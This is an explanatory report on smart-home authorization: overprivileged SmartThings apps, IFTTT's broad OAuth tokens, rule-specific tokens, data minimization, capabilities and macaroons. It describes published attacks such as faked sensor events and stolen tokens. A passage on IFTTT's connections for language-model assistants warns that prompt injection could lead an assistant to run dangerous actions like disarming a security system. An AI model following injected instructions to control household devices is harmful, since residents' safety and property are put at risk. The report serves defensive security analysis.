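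The company said that SmartThings was still working on the platform to "systematically prevent these potential vulnerabilities in the future", which suggests that the underlying design had not changed. The measures it listed made it harder for a dangerous app to reach users, but none limited a battery monitor to battery readings or stopped apps from faking events.

A user on the SmartThings forum argued that whole-device access was not a bug, because the platform had always used capabilities to filter the list of devices, never to restrict apps. The same user had repeatedly warned that any app could change the mode and proposed making apps ask for permission first. If that description is right, fixing the problem required a new permission system, a much larger job than a security patch.

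### The objection that the victim had to make a mistake

SmartThings argued that the attacks depended mainly on a user installing a malicious app or a developer ignoring the company's security guidelines. The company told SecurityWeek, in *SmartThings Flaws Expose Smart Homes to Hacker Attacks*, that its review process would have kept the malicious apps out of the store. The Pwnie Awards, which security researchers give for successes and failures in their field, nominated the study for Best Junk or Stunt Hack. *The 2016 Pwnie Nominee For Best Junk or Stunt Hack* (2016) joked that the study left the problem of tricking the victim "as an exercise for the reader". The conference where the researchers presented the paper gave it a Distinguished Practical Paper Award.

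Three of the attacks required the user to install a malicious app, and the attack that planted a door code required a user to follow a link and log in. The researchers did not report any attacks on real homes, so their study does not show how likely such attacks were.

Review could also have stopped some malicious apps, though a disguised app might fool reviewers as well as users. The researchers ran their battery monitor on their own equipment, so the experiment does not show whether a SmartThings reviewer would have approved it. Users could also install code they found elsewhere, and SmartThings warned that code from untrusted sources was risky.

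The planted door code is the hardest case for the company's argument because it did not require a malicious app. The user had chosen a popular, honest app and logged in on the real SmartThings site. The developer had made mistakes, but the platform had let the app set PIN codes even though the app had not requested that ability. Permissions are supposed to limit the damage when users or developers make such mistakes. According to Rahmati and colleagues, the attacks depended both on users accepting requests without realizing the risk and on apps having more permissions than they needed.

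Users who installed a malicious app also had little reason to expect what it could do. Someone who connected a battery monitor to a lock had agreed to let it check the battery, and someone who gave an app no access to any device could reasonably have assumed that it could not set off a siren.

Another SmartThings forum user doubted that narrower permissions would help, because people tend to approve whatever an app requests. An app that controls a whole house might also need dozens of permissions, and few users would study them all. This is a serious problem for any design that relies on users to make more decisions, but less so for the battery monitor, which had requested only `capability.battery`. SmartThings could have granted that capability alone without asking the user another question.

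## Access tokens held by IFTTT and similar services

To plant a door code on SmartThings, researchers needed a user to follow a link and log in. A trigger-action service such as IFTTT keeps access tokens for all its users' accounts, so someone who broke into it could control devices in many homes without tricking the residents. The tokens also work while users are asleep or away.

*Decentralized Action Integrity for Trigger-Action IoT Platforms* (Fernandes, Rahmati et al., 2018) surveyed seven such services, including IFTTT, Zapier and Microsoft Flow. All seven used OAuth and had a centralized design in which a break-in could expose every user's tokens. IFTTT then had 11 million users and ran about a billion rules a month. It now reports more than 30 million users.

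The researchers based their concern on break-ins at other companies, such as Equifax and Dropbox, rather than on any known attack on IFTTT. Later work found weaknesses in trigger-action services themselves. *Fixing the Dripping TAP* (2024) reports that third parties write most of the apps on these services. In *SandTrap*, Ahmadpanah, Hedin and colleagues (2021) showed that malicious apps could attack IFTTT, Zapier and the open-source Node-RED, in some cases stealing user data and in others taking control of an entire platform.

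### Excess over a rule and excess over a channel

IFTTT connects to each outside service through a channel. A channel offers triggers, which are events that can start a rule, and actions, which a rule can carry out. In late 2016, IFTTT renamed channels "services" and rules "Applets". The channel for Particle, a company that makes small internet-connected chips for electronics projects, had four triggers and two actions. A user might have had a single rule, which sent a notification whenever a chip published an event.

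| Operation on the chip | Used by the rule | Offered by the channel | Allowed by the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report a new event | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call a function on the chip | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reprogram the chip | No | No | Yes |

The ability to call a function is excess over this user's rule, and it would stop being excess if the user made another rule that needed it. The ability to reprogram the chip is excess over the whole channel, because no IFTTT rule could use it. As set differences, the two are:

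excess over a user's rules = operations the channel offers − operations the rules use

excess over the channel = operations the token allows − operations the channel needs

An IFTTT token could grant more access than a rule needed or more than the whole channel needed, and these two kinds of excess had different causes. IFTTT asked users to authorize each channel once, rather than once per rule, so the token had to cover every rule a user might later create. Channels averaged 3.5 triggers and two actions, while a rule at that time used one of each. A token exceeded the channel's needs when the outside service offered only broad scopes, or when the channel's developer requested more than the channel needed. Either IFTTT or the outside company could write a channel, so it was often unclear which was at fault.

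IFTTT tried to keep dangerous operations away from users. For example, it offered no action for deleting Google Drive files, although its Google Drive token could delete them. Leaving the action out prevented a badly designed rule from deleting someone's files, but did not stop an attacker who had stolen the token from doing so.

### Measuring what the tokens allowed

Only *Decoupled-IFTTT*, the researchers' 2017 preprint, reports their full measurement of IFTTT. IFTTT had 297 channels in April 2016, when they collected their data. They connected 170 to a test account and recorded the authorization screen and request for 128. Most of the others needed no account, worked only through a phone app, or required a device or subscription that the researchers did not have.

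On 122 of the 128 screens, users could only accept all the requested access or refuse it. Evernote and LinkedIn let them choose how long the access would last. Four services, including SmartThings, let them choose which data or devices to share. Seventy-six screens described the access adequately, 25 described it vaguely and 27 did not describe it.

For 107 of the 128 channels, the scope in IFTTT's request did not identify a specific operation. In 77 cases it was "ifttt", in 26 it was missing, and in four it was a general term such as "app". A service could define "ifttt" to cover exactly what its channel needs, so the researchers had to test what the tokens could do to determine whether their access was too broad.

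The researchers could not intercept IFTTT's own tokens because these passed directly between the companies' servers. For most channels, they instead built an imitation of IFTTT, requested the same scope and received an equivalent token. They then called each operation in the outside service's API twice, once with the working token and once with a deliberately damaged copy. Many calls failed even with the working token because the researchers had filled in random values, but they could usually tell from the error messages whether it had passed the permission check. They counted an operation as excess only if they judged that none of the channel's triggers or actions could need it.

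The researchers tested 941 operations across 24 channels and found that 18 of the channels (75%) were overprivileged, including all eight for purely online services and 10 of the 16 for physical devices. The table gives six examples.

| Channel | Operations tested | Excess | Needed | Access unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 217 | 172 | 18 | 27 |
| MyFox Home Control | 72 | 61 | 9 | 2 |
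| Particle | 34 | 15 | 6 | 13 |
| Ubi (voice-controlled device) | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Netatmo Thermostat | 6 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Nest Thermostat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The MyFox channel could arm and disarm a home security system. Its token could also stop the cameras from recording, turn on the heaters and switch electrical devices on or off. The researchers used the Particle token to reprogram a chip with a single request.

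Of the 941 operations, 625 were excess. The preprint reports an average of 26 per overprivileged channel, but its own counts show that 26 is the average across all 24 channels. The 18 overprivileged channels averaged about 35. Facebook alone accounts for more than a quarter of the excess operations, so these averages are a poor guide to a typical home device.

The 75% figure also does not describe IFTTT as a whole. The researchers could measure only 69 channels, and from these they chose all 16 for physical devices and eight of the most popular others. They had to leave out services with interfaces available only to IFTTT. Such an interface may offer little beyond the channel's own triggers and actions, so leaving them out may have raised the share of overprivileged channels.

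Some of the favorable results are also weak evidence. Four of the six channels without detected excess, including all three for Nest devices, had only one operation to test. Counting operations cannot show whether a single operation grants too much access.

The 2018 conference version omits the figures for the 128 screens, the 107 opaque scopes and the 18 overprivileged channels. It instead presents case studies of Google Drive, Particle and MyFox, all of which had overprivileged tokens. Fernandes and colleagues explain that they did not aim to be exhaustive because overprivilege was already a known problem with OAuth. The conference version therefore supports the claim that IFTTT held dangerously broad tokens for some home devices, but only the preprint supports a claim about how many.

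### Why narrower scopes are not enough

IFTTT's tokens would have been dangerous even if each had allowed only what its channel needed. The MyFox channel included an action that disarmed the security system, so a thief with a correctly scoped token could still have disarmed it.

The researchers considered several other remedies:

- Users could approve a separate, narrow token for each rule. They would then face many more permission screens, and a thief could still use each token at any time.
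- Tokens could expire quickly unless the service renewed them. Outside services could then refuse to renew a stolen token, but only after someone had noticed the break-in.
- Rules could run on the user's own phone or home hub. This would remove the central store of tokens, along with the convenience and reliability of a cloud service.
- Software could look for operations that did not match the user's rules. An attacker could do harm until the software detected the problem.

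### Tokens for a single rule

The researchers' own design keeps the cloud service but assumes that an attacker may control it. Each user installs a client, such as a phone app, from a different developer. The client holds the powerful tokens, and the cloud service receives only rule-specific tokens, each of which allows one operation with fixed settings, such as setting a thermostat to 68°F.

For the rule that turns off the oven when the alarm detects smoke, setup works as follows:

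1. The user connects the alarm and oven accounts in the client, logging in and approving access once for each. Each company gives the client a transfer token, which the client can exchange for rule-specific tokens without showing the user another permission screen.
2. The user selects "smoke detected" as the trigger. The client sends its transfer token to the alarm company and receives a token that can only request notice of that event. It also receives a certificate for checking the alarm company's digital signatures.
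3. The user selects "turn off oven" as the action. The client sends the oven company its transfer token, the alarm company's certificate, the user's ID at the alarm company, and the names of the trigger and action. The oven company records these details and issues a token tied to them.
4. The client sends the two rule-specific tokens to the cloud service and keeps the transfer tokens.

The user's selections in the second and third steps replace extra permission screens. The client may use a transfer token only when the user makes such a selection.

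When the alarm detects smoke, the alarm company sends the cloud service a signed message with the time, an expiry period, the name of the trigger, the user's ID and any data from the event. The cloud service forwards the message to the oven company with the rule-specific token for the oven. The oven company makes the following checks before it turns off the oven.

| The oven company checks that | Misuse this prevents |
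|---|---|
| The alarm company's signature is valid | Inventing or altering an event |
| The message is newer than the last one and has not expired | Reusing an old event |
| The trigger is the one the user selected | Using a different event from the same alarm |
| The user ID matches | Using an event from another user's home |
| The operation and its settings match the rule | Turning the oven on instead of off |

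The 2018 version added the user ID. Without it, someone who controlled the cloud service could have set off their own smoke alarm and used the signed message to run the same rule in other people's homes.

Some rules depend on a comparison, such as whether the temperature is above 80°F. A compromised cloud service could request a signed temperature reading, ignore the comparison and run the action anyway. The client therefore gives the condition to the company that carries out the action, and that company checks it against the signed reading.

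An attacker who took over the cloud service could still read the data passing through it or stop rules from running. The design also trusts the outside companies to report events truthfully, since a valid signature shows only that the alarm company reported smoke. In the SmartThings attack that faked a carbon monoxide alert, the platform accepted the false event, and a signature added afterwards would have made it look genuine.

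A stolen or malicious client could leak one user's transfer tokens, but an attacker would have to target each user separately to get everyone's. If a user lost their phone, existing rules would keep running, but the user would have to reconnect their accounts on a new device before creating new rules.

### Costs and obstacles

Both versions of the study report that the design added less than 15 milliseconds to each rule's running time, excluding network delays. It also reduced the number of rules the system could handle each second by 2.5%, from 96.46 to 94.03. The standard deviations, 5.74 for the ordinary system and 8.48 for the new design, were larger than this difference, so the true slowdown could be smaller or larger. Each rule needed an extra 3.5 kilobytes of storage.

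These measurements compare the design with a simplified copy of IFTTT that the researchers built, using their own to-do list and email service. They suggest that the extra checks add little overhead, but they do not show how the design would perform with real devices and companies. The researchers had not formally verified the protocol.

The larger obstacle is that outside services have to adopt the design. A rule gets the full protection only if the trigger's company signs its events and the action's company checks them. IFTTT connects to hundreds of companies, and each would have to change its software to reduce a risk that comes mainly from IFTTT's store of tokens.

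To make the change easier, the researchers provided a software library that requires one added line of code for each operation a company wants to protect. They also found that Zapier's cloud service did not need to be modified to carry the signed messages. For companies that had not yet adopted the design, they proposed a proxy that would translate between the new tokens and the company's ordinary ones. The proxy would hold broad access, so it would have to be as secure as the company's own service.

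### More data than a rule needs

A token can also release too much data, even if it allows no unnecessary operations. Chen, Alhanahnah and colleagues call this attribute-level overprivilege in their slides on *Practical Data Access Minimization in Trigger-Action Platforms*, to distinguish it from token-level overprivilege. An attribute here is a piece of data about an event, such as the subject line of an email.

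IFTTT's *General API requirements*, its technical rules for outside services, show how the excess arises. When IFTTT checks a trigger, the service returns the 50 most recent events by default, even if IFTTT has already received them. Each event includes all the data the trigger defines. To flash a lamp when a new photo appears in an album, IFTTT needs only a signal that the photo has arrived, but it may also receive the photo's web address, tags and posting time. For a door lock, the reply could include the last 50 times someone opened the door.

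The same researchers, Chen and colleagues, built minTAP to remove this excess. A rule already implies which data it needs, so minTAP analyzes the rule and releases only that data to IFTTT. In tests on rules that real users had created, it removed a median of four sensitive attributes per rule. It requires no changes to IFTTT, which makes it easier to introduce than a system that needs IFTTT's cooperation. But the data must be filtered before it reaches IFTTT, so someone still has to add the filtering on the outside service's side.

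It is difficult to decide in advance what a rule needs when its actions depend on conditions. Suppose a rule emails a camera image if motion occurs at night and does nothing during the day. Sending IFTTT an image every time motion occurs would give it daytime images that the rule never uses.

*LazyTAP* (Ahmadpanah, Hedin and Sabelfeld, 2023) addresses this by delaying the transfer of each piece of data until the rule's code tries to read it. In the example, the outside service would send the image only after the code had checked that it was night. LazyTAP also handles rules that collect data from several services. In the paper's tests, it reduced unnecessary data by an average of 95% compared with IFTTT and 38% compared with minTAP.

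Both systems still let the trigger-action service see the data that a rule does use. Under the design with rule-specific tokens, an attacker could learn a great deal about a household by watching its rules run. *Data Privacy in Trigger-Action Systems* (Chen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2020) proposed eTAP, which addresses this gap by running rules without giving the service readable user data.

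### Delegation between vendors' clouds

Device makers also give one another access to users' devices. A user can connect Philips Hue lights and SmartThings devices to Google Home, for example, and control them all from there. Each maker's cloud service then delegates some of its control to Google's.

*Shattered Chain of Trust* (Yuan, Jia and colleagues, 2020) examined how device clouds delegate access. Companies had devised their own methods because there was no standard one. The researchers built a partly automated tool to look for flaws in these methods, then confirmed the flaws by carrying out attacks. An attacker could gain unauthorized access to another person's devices, including smart locks, or impersonate a device to trigger others. The companies acknowledged the problems.

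Delegation is difficult to secure because each company enforces only its own rules. Suppose a landlord connects a lock maker's cloud to a second company's home app and shares the app with a guest. Removing the guest from the app when they leave does not end their access if they kept a token or identifier that the lock maker still accepts. Narrower scopes would limit what the guest could do with it, but the two companies would also have to coordinate to end access.

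### IFTTT's authorization in 2026

IFTTT is still designed to hold tokens that grant more access than a user's rules need. The default scope is still "ifttt", and IFTTT instructs outside services to make it cover every trigger and action they offer. Users therefore don't have to authorize a service again when they create a new rule. A service can specify a different scope.

IFTTT also requires long-lasting access. If a service's access tokens expire, it must also issue refresh tokens, which IFTTT uses to get new access tokens, and the refresh tokens must not expire. If a service does not use refresh tokens, its access tokens must never expire. A thief who obtained IFTTT's stored credentials could therefore keep using them until the user or the service revoked them.

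Depending on the service, a token may permit more than the whole channel offers. IFTTT now has services create a separate web address for each trigger and action. If a service accepts IFTTT's tokens only at those addresses, a stolen token can do only what the channel offers. If the service also accepts them elsewhere, it may have the same problem Particle did. The 2016 measurements do not show how common either arrangement is today.

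IFTTT's design guidelines require a service's authorization screen to make clear that the user is giving IFTTT "some degree of access and control" and to outline what information the companies will exchange. The guidelines do not require services to let users approve only part of the access. Users can revoke a token by removing the service from their IFTTT account, which also stops any rules that depend on it.

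### Access for language-model agents

Language-model agents can now use the accounts people have connected to IFTTT. In May, IFTTT (2026) published a guide to connecting Claude through MCP, and the service also supports ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot Studio, Perplexity and several other products. The user signs in to IFTTT and approves the connection through OAuth. The assistant then sends requests to IFTTT, which carries them out on the connected accounts.

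Anthropic's *IFTTT* page in its directory of connections for Claude lists 14 tools. `run_action` performs an action immediately, `run_query` retrieves information, and `create_applet` and `enable_applet` set up rules that keep running after the conversation ends. None of the tools is specific to one device or operation. An assistant uses `run_action` both to add a row to a spreadsheet and to change a thermostat, so allowing or blocking that tool does not separate harmless actions from dangerous ones.

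According to IFTTT, the assistant can use any service connected to the user's IFTTT account, and the setup instructions include no step for choosing which services to share. IFTTT promotes this as a convenience because existing services are "immediately available" to the assistant. Microsoft's *IFTTT MCP Server Streamable (Preview)* lists a limit of 100 calls per minute per connection, which restricts how fast an agent can act but not which actions it can take.

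When IFTTT only ran fixed rules, an action that no rule used was mainly a danger if someone broke in. An assistant can now call that action in normal use, and a prompt injection could lead it to do so. Someone who connected a security system to IFTTT just to receive alerts may also have let an assistant disarm it, if the channel offers that action. Any access the token grants beyond the channel's actions is less exposed, because the assistant can reach only the actions that IFTTT offers. An assistant connected to the Particle channel of 2016 could have called a function on a chip but not reprogrammed it.

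Zapier's version appears to let users set narrower limits. Zapier describes an MCP server as holding the apps and actions that the user's AI can use, so a user could leave out the door lock. However, several assistants can share one server, which would give them all the same access. Zapier also issues connection tokens to developers who write their own connections. It warns that these tokens are long-lived and that developers must never distribute them.

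On 28 October 2026, IFTTT added a service that lets an AI agent act as the trigger or the action in a rule. In IFTTT's *Put AI to work for you*, its chief executive, Linden Tibbets, argues that the fixed "if this, then that" structure makes AI safe to leave running, because the user sets up each rule, understands it and can turn it off. This argument is reasonable for a rule with a specific trigger and action, but it does not cover `run_action`, which an assistant can use without any rule.

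Rule-specific tokens, at least in their original form, would not cover such requests either. An oven company can demand proof of smoke because the user chose smoke as the trigger in advance, but there is no trigger to prove when an assistant decides to turn on the oven during a conversation.

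## Capabilities in the strict security sense

In the strict security sense, a capability refers to one particular object, such as the front-door lock, and carries the right to use it. Computer scientists have studied capabilities of this kind since the 1960s. A rule-specific token grants a similarly narrow permission, letting a cloud service do one thing to one device. SmartThings capabilities are broader, and Rahmati and colleagues class them as ordinary permissions. Any developer could request `capability.lock` by typing its name, and it did not refer to any particular lock.

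### The original definition

Shapiro (2004), in *Thinking About Capabilities*, credits the term "capability" to Dennis and Van Horn, whose 1966 paper *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* dealt with computers that ran many users' programs at once. Each computation had a list of capabilities, each containing a pointer to an object, such as a segment of memory, and a record of the permitted actions, such as reading or writing. A program used a capability by giving its position in the list. Programs could change the list only through instructions that the core system software carried out, so they could not forge capabilities.

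A program could also start another program with fewer powers. The `grant` instruction copied a capability to the second program's list and could leave out some of the permitted actions. For example, the first program could pass on the right to run a piece of code without the right to read it. It could never grant more than it had. The `ungrant` instruction removed a capability from the second program's list. Security researchers now call these operations delegation (passing on a capability), attenuation (narrowing it) and revocation (taking it back).

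The closest thing to a strict capability in SmartThings was the variable `lock1` in the demonstration app, which identified the user's chosen lock and let the app operate it. Because of whole-device binding, however, `lock1` could not be limited to only some of the lock's operations.

### Access control lists

The main alternative to capabilities is an access control list, which is stored with an object and records who may use it and how. The two approaches can describe the same permissions, as in this example:

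| | Front-door lock | Siren |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-lock app | Lock | None |
| Battery monitor | Read battery | Read battery |
| Alarm panel | None | Sound, silence |

An access control list corresponds to a column of the table, and a program's list of capabilities corresponds to a row. Because the table's contents are the same either way, many people concluded that the two approaches were equivalent. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that they are not, because the table leaves out how programs refer to objects and how permissions change.

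With an access control list, a program supplies the name of an object, and the system then checks the list to see whether the program may use it. With the capabilities that Miller and colleagues favor, a program cannot refer to an object without also having the right to use it.

This difference matters for confused deputies, such as the compiler that overwrote its company's billing records. Hardy explains that the compiler had some authority of its own and some from the user who ran it, and could not specify which it was using. The company added an instruction for choosing between the two, but some programs needed more than two. With capabilities, the user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file. The user had none for the billing records, so could not have made the compiler overwrite them.

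Miller and colleagues also argue that access control lists usually identify user accounts, so every program a person runs gets all of that person's access. This argument is weaker for smart-home platforms, which already give each app its own permissions.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, used a small model programming language to prove that access control and capabilities differ. Under access control, a program could obtain a reference it had no right to write to, and the system stopped it only when it tried to write. Under capabilities, the program could not obtain the reference at all.

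### Identifiers and tokens that resemble capabilities

The SmartThings and IFTTT studies describe three kinds of identifier or token that have some properties of a strict capability but lack others.

| | SmartThings device identifier | OAuth bearer token | Rule-specific token for an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it refers to | One device | Usually an account or an app | One operation with fixed settings |
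| What it allows | Reading the device's events | Anything within its scope | Running that operation |
| Whether possession is enough | Yes | Yes | No, the holder also needs a signed event |

The device identifier worked much like a capability for reading events, although it gave no right to send commands. But SmartThings treated it as a harmless name. Fernandes and colleagues note that the identifier was not specific to one app. The platform therefore could not give one app a narrower version or revoke one app's copy.

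Possession is also enough to use a bearer token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) does not require the holder to prove possession of a secret key. But the token usually does not identify the device or operation the holder wants, so each request has to name them separately. In the attack that planted a door code, the token gave the researchers access to a SmartApp, and their request named a command that the SmartApp then ran with its own authority. Miller and colleagues warn that confused deputies are likely when names and authority are passed separately and a program has to recombine them.

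Bearer tokens are also easier to pass on than most strict capabilities. Miller and colleagues compare this kind of credential to a door key, which its owner can copy and give to anyone. In the object-capability systems they favor, a program can pass a capability only to a program it already has a capability to contact.

The rule-specific token is the most precise of the three, but the company that receives it also requires a signed event. This departs from the strict definition, under which holding a capability is enough to use it. The requirement also makes the token safer, since a thief can do little with the token alone.

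### How to make a narrower capability

Suppose a homeowner wants to give an app a capability that lets it lock a door but not unlock it, and that expires at midnight. In an object-capability system, a small intermediary program could hold the full capability for the lock, accept only the lock command and stop working at midnight. The app would get a capability for the intermediary and have no way to reach the lock directly.

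Smart homes often involve several companies' servers, so a credential may have to travel between them as data. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz et al., 2014) proposes a bearer token for such systems. A macaroon contains conditions called caveats, and anyone who holds it can add caveats but cannot remove existing ones.

Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and a message to produce a short code. Without the key, nobody can practically work out the correct code for a message, and the code does not reveal the key. For the homeowner's door, the codes would form this chain:

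```
s0 = HMAC(K,  identifier)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "device = front door")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "operation = lock")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "time < midnight")
```

1. The lock company chooses a secret key, K, and a random identifier for the macaroon. It computes s0 and s1, then gives the homeowner's phone the identifier, the first caveat and s1.
2. The phone adds the other two caveats. Each code is the key for the next one, so the phone can compute s2 and s3 without knowing K or contacting the company.
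3. The phone gives the app the identifier, all three caveats and s3. It keeps s1 and s2 to itself.
4. To lock the door, the app sends the macaroon with its request. The company recomputes the chain from K, checks that the result is s3, and checks that the request meets every caveat.

If the app deleted the caveat "operation = lock", the company's result would no longer match. To produce a matching code, the app would need s1, which it never received. Adding "operation = unlock" would not help either, because every caveat must hold and no request can be for both operations.

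The app can pass on its access in the same way, without involving the homeowner's phone or the lock company. For example, it could give a cleaner's phone a copy with the extra caveat "time < 6 p.m.", and the cleaner could not extend that limit.

A caveat can also require proof from another service. For example, the homeowner's phone could add a caveat requiring a login service to confirm that a request comes from a particular guest. The phone creates a new key and puts two encrypted copies in the caveat, one for the login service and one for the lock company. After checking the guest's identity, the login service uses the key to issue a second macaroon, which the guest's phone sends with the first. The lock company can verify the second macaroon without any direct relationship with the login service.

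The lock company can enforce only the caveats it can check. If its software treated locking and unlocking as one operation, a macaroon could not permit one without the other. Leaving out a caveat can also be risky, because a macaroon that named the door but no operation would cover any operation the company added later, such as setting PIN codes. Birgisson and colleagues suggest that a service could refuse to accept existing macaroons for a newly added operation.

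Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle to using macaroons. In a Python prototype, adding a caveat took about 55 microseconds and verifying a macaroon took about 96. The lack of a standard may be a bigger obstacle. Madden (2024) explains in a set of slides how macaroons can serve as OAuth tokens, with the scope and expiry time as caveats, but lists the lack of a standard among the reasons not to use them.

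### Can an owner take a capability back?

Miller and colleagues describe a way to revoke access granted through a capability, which critics have argued is impossible. They agree that nobody can remove a capability from a program that holds it, but they show how to make it useless. Suppose a homeowner's program wants to share a lock with a guest's program. It creates a forwarder, which passes messages to the lock, and gives the guest's program a capability for the forwarder. It keeps a separate capability for switching the forwarder off. Once the homeowner's program uses that capability, the guest's program can no longer reach the lock, even though it still holds its own capability. Any program that received the capability from the guest's program also loses access.

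The homeowner's program has to set up the forwarder before it shares access to the lock. To revoke one person's access without revoking another's, it needs a separate forwarder for each person.

In a mailing-list message, Frantz (2015) quotes another member's complaint that the 2003 paper "cheats a bit" by answering criticisms of capabilities with extensions to the model. This is not a strong objection to forwarders, because they are ordinary programs in an object-capability system rather than extensions to the model. Miller and Shapiro argue in *Paradigm Regained* that the supposed proofs that revocation is impossible considered only the arrangement of access rights. That analysis overlooks what a program like a forwarder can do.

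The complaint that capabilities cannot be revoked applies more strongly to tokens. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that revocation is impossible if capabilities work just like keys. Macaroons get around this with short expiry times, lists of canceled macaroons, or caveats that require recent proof from a service that tracks revocations. A short expiry time suits a guest's visit, but an app that locks the door every night would need regular renewals. An app that depends on a revocation service could not lock the door while that service was down.

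### Leaks and hidden copies

Another objection is that capabilities can leak. In 1984, Boebert described a system in which a program with low security clearance saved a capability in memory that a program with high clearance could read. The second program could then use the capability to write secrets where the first could read them. Miller and colleagues reply that this attack works only if programs can send capabilities wherever they can send data, which most capability systems prevent.

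Smart-home services that use tokens cannot rely on this reply, because a token is data. A malicious SmartThings app could have texted a token to an attacker as easily as it texted PIN codes. Caveats can make a stolen macaroon less useful, for example by limiting it to one network address or a few seconds, but they cannot stop anyone from copying it.

It can also be hard to find out who has access. An access control list for a lock names everyone who may use it, but a lock company that issued macaroons instead might not know who had received copies. The company could add a caveat requiring an auditing service to approve each use, which would show who was using the macaroon but would not reveal unused copies. Object-capability systems are easier to analyze because capabilities can spread only between programs that are already connected, directly or through others.

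Access control lists can also be misleading about who can affect a device. In the false-alarm attack, a list for the siren would have included the alarm panel but not the attacker's app, which caused the panel to sound the siren.

### What users would have to understand

Narrower permissions could require users to make more decisions. Rahmati and colleagues warn that if apps had to request each operation separately, users would tire of the requests and make poor security choices.

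Birgisson and colleagues argue that users don't need to know macaroons exist, because software can add caveats when a user chooses what to share and with whom.

This approach would suit the SmartThings battery monitor, but it would help less with an app that needs to unlock the door. Software could limit such an app to one door and certain hours, but the user would still have to decide whether to trust it. The published evaluation of macaroons measures their speed, so it does not show whether people would choose sensible limits.

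### Which parts of the false-alarm attack capabilities would have stopped

In the false-alarm attack, an app with no permissions faked a carbon monoxide reading, and an alarm panel sounded the siren in response. Strict capabilities could have blocked a step the attack needed.

| Step | Effect of strict capabilities |
|---|---|
| The attacker's app learns the detector's identifier | The app might still learn it, but the identifier alone would give no access |
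| The app raises an event as the detector | Blocked, if raising the event requires a capability that only the detector's handler holds |
| The alarm panel acts on a false reading | Not blocked |
| The panel sounds the siren | Not blocked, because the panel needs this access to do its job |

The protection depends on using capabilities for events as well as commands, because the attacker's app never sent the siren a command.

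Even with both covered, the panel could have been a confused deputy. Rajani and colleagues proved that capabilities cannot prevent every confused-deputy attack. They can stop many attacks in which the attacker names the object to misuse, as the user did with the billing records. But an attacker can also influence a deputy's decision without naming the object. The false alarm happened this way. The attacker's app supplied only a reading, and the panel's own code triggered the siren.

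Rajani and colleagues found that capabilities would prevent all such attacks if programs obeyed certain restrictions, but they say these restrictions would make their model language useless for almost all practical purposes. They instead propose tracking where each piece of data came from. A smart-home platform could then record that a carbon monoxide reading came from another app and stop it from triggering the siren, though this would not catch false readings from a compromised detector.

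## Grouping device operations by function, device or risk

A platform has to decide whether a single permission covers the whole home, one type of device, one device, one of the device's functions, or a single operation. Rahmati and colleagues proposed grouping each function's operations by risk, so that an app could request only the less dangerous ones. The table shows the access each choice would give an app that only needs to lock the front door every evening.

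| Unit of permission | What the app could do |
|---|---|
| Whole home | Anything, on every device |
| Device type | Anything, on every lock |
| Device | Anything on the front-door lock, including setting PIN codes |
| Function | Lock and unlock the front door and read its status |
| Risk level within a function | Lock the front door |
| Single operation | Lock the front door |

`lock()` is the only operation in the lock function that Rahmati and colleagues rated below high risk, so its risk level within that function covers only that operation. Risk levels separate the operations of other functions less cleanly.

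### Platforms in 2016

Apps on the original SmartThings requested access by function, and over 55% of the apps did not use everything included in the functions they requested. Fernandes and colleagues also examined how three competing platforms divided access. Apple's HomeKit gave an app access to either all the devices in a home or none of them, and Vera's controller worked much the same way. AllJoyn, a framework for connecting devices from different manufacturers, allowed separate access rules for each interface, a group of related operations on a device or app.

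HomeKit's approach was simple for users, but an app for dimming the lights would also get access to a connected door lock. AllJoyn could give the app access to the lights without the lock, but it had no standard set of interfaces yet, and users had to set up the access rules themselves when they installed an app. The researchers considered this a barrier for ordinary users.

None of these platforms grouped operations by how dangerous they were.

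### Nest and Philips Hue

*A Study of Data Store-based Home Automation* compared Google's Nest, which had 15 permissions, with a platform that effectively had one. Nest mostly divided access by device type, with separate read and read/write permissions. An app that displayed the temperature could request "Thermostat read", while one that changed it needed "Thermostat read/write". The home's "away" status had its own permissions.

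To check whether Nest enforced these divisions, the researchers wrote 15 test apps, each with a different permission, and connected them to a simulated home. Each app tried to read and change every value in Nest's store of data. The permissions allowed exactly what Nest's documentation described. Some sensitive values, such as the web address of a camera's video feed, were read-only for all apps.

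Developers still requested more access than they needed. The researchers connected 39 apps to Nest and found that 13 described their permissions incorrectly. In nine of the 15 errors, an app requested read/write access for a purpose that only required reading. For example, the app for Chamberlain's garage-door openers requested permission to change the thermostat so that it could display the temperature. Nest instructed developers to choose read access in such cases, but an example in its documentation contained the same mistake. The researchers judged what the apps needed from the developers' descriptions, so some apps may have used the extra access for something the descriptions did not mention.

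Philips Hue gave every authorized app the same access. This was risky even though Hue controls only lights, because the access included the list of authorized apps. Normally, a user had to press a physical button on the Hue bridge to add an app. The researchers' test app could change the value that recorded the button press, which let it add other apps without the user's consent. It could also remove apps, and the researchers used it to disconnect Alexa and Google Home. Philips confirmed the problem and planned to change its access rules.

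Nest's narrower permissions did not prevent an attack that turned off a security camera by changing the home's status. The researchers demonstrated it using TP-Link's Kasa app, which controlled a smart switch. On an older Android tablet, the app accepted a false security certificate, so they could steal its access token over a shared network. They used the token to set the status to "home", and the camera stopped recording.

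The researchers did not consider the Kasa app overprivileged. Dividing the camera's permissions more finely would not have stopped the attack, because the attack did not use them. TP-Link has since fixed the certificate flaw.

### Current permissions on SmartThings

SmartThings now divides access mainly by the kind of action an app can take. SmartThings' *API Access App Setup* lists the scopes that an outside app can request through OAuth, including these:

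| Scope | What it allows |
|---|---|
| `r:devices:*` | Reading all devices |
| `x:devices:*` | Sending commands to all devices |
| `w:devices:*` | Renaming or deleting devices |
| `x:locations:*` | Changing a home's mode |
| `r:security:locations:*:armstate` | Reading whether the security system is armed |

The asterisk means "all", and an app can be limited to a specific device instead. No scope covers locks but not lights, or locking but not unlocking.

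This design would have helped with the battery monitor that could unlock doors on the original platform. A battery monitor can now request only read access, which does not let it send commands. An app that locks the door at night could still unlock it, because the scope for sending commands covers both actions.

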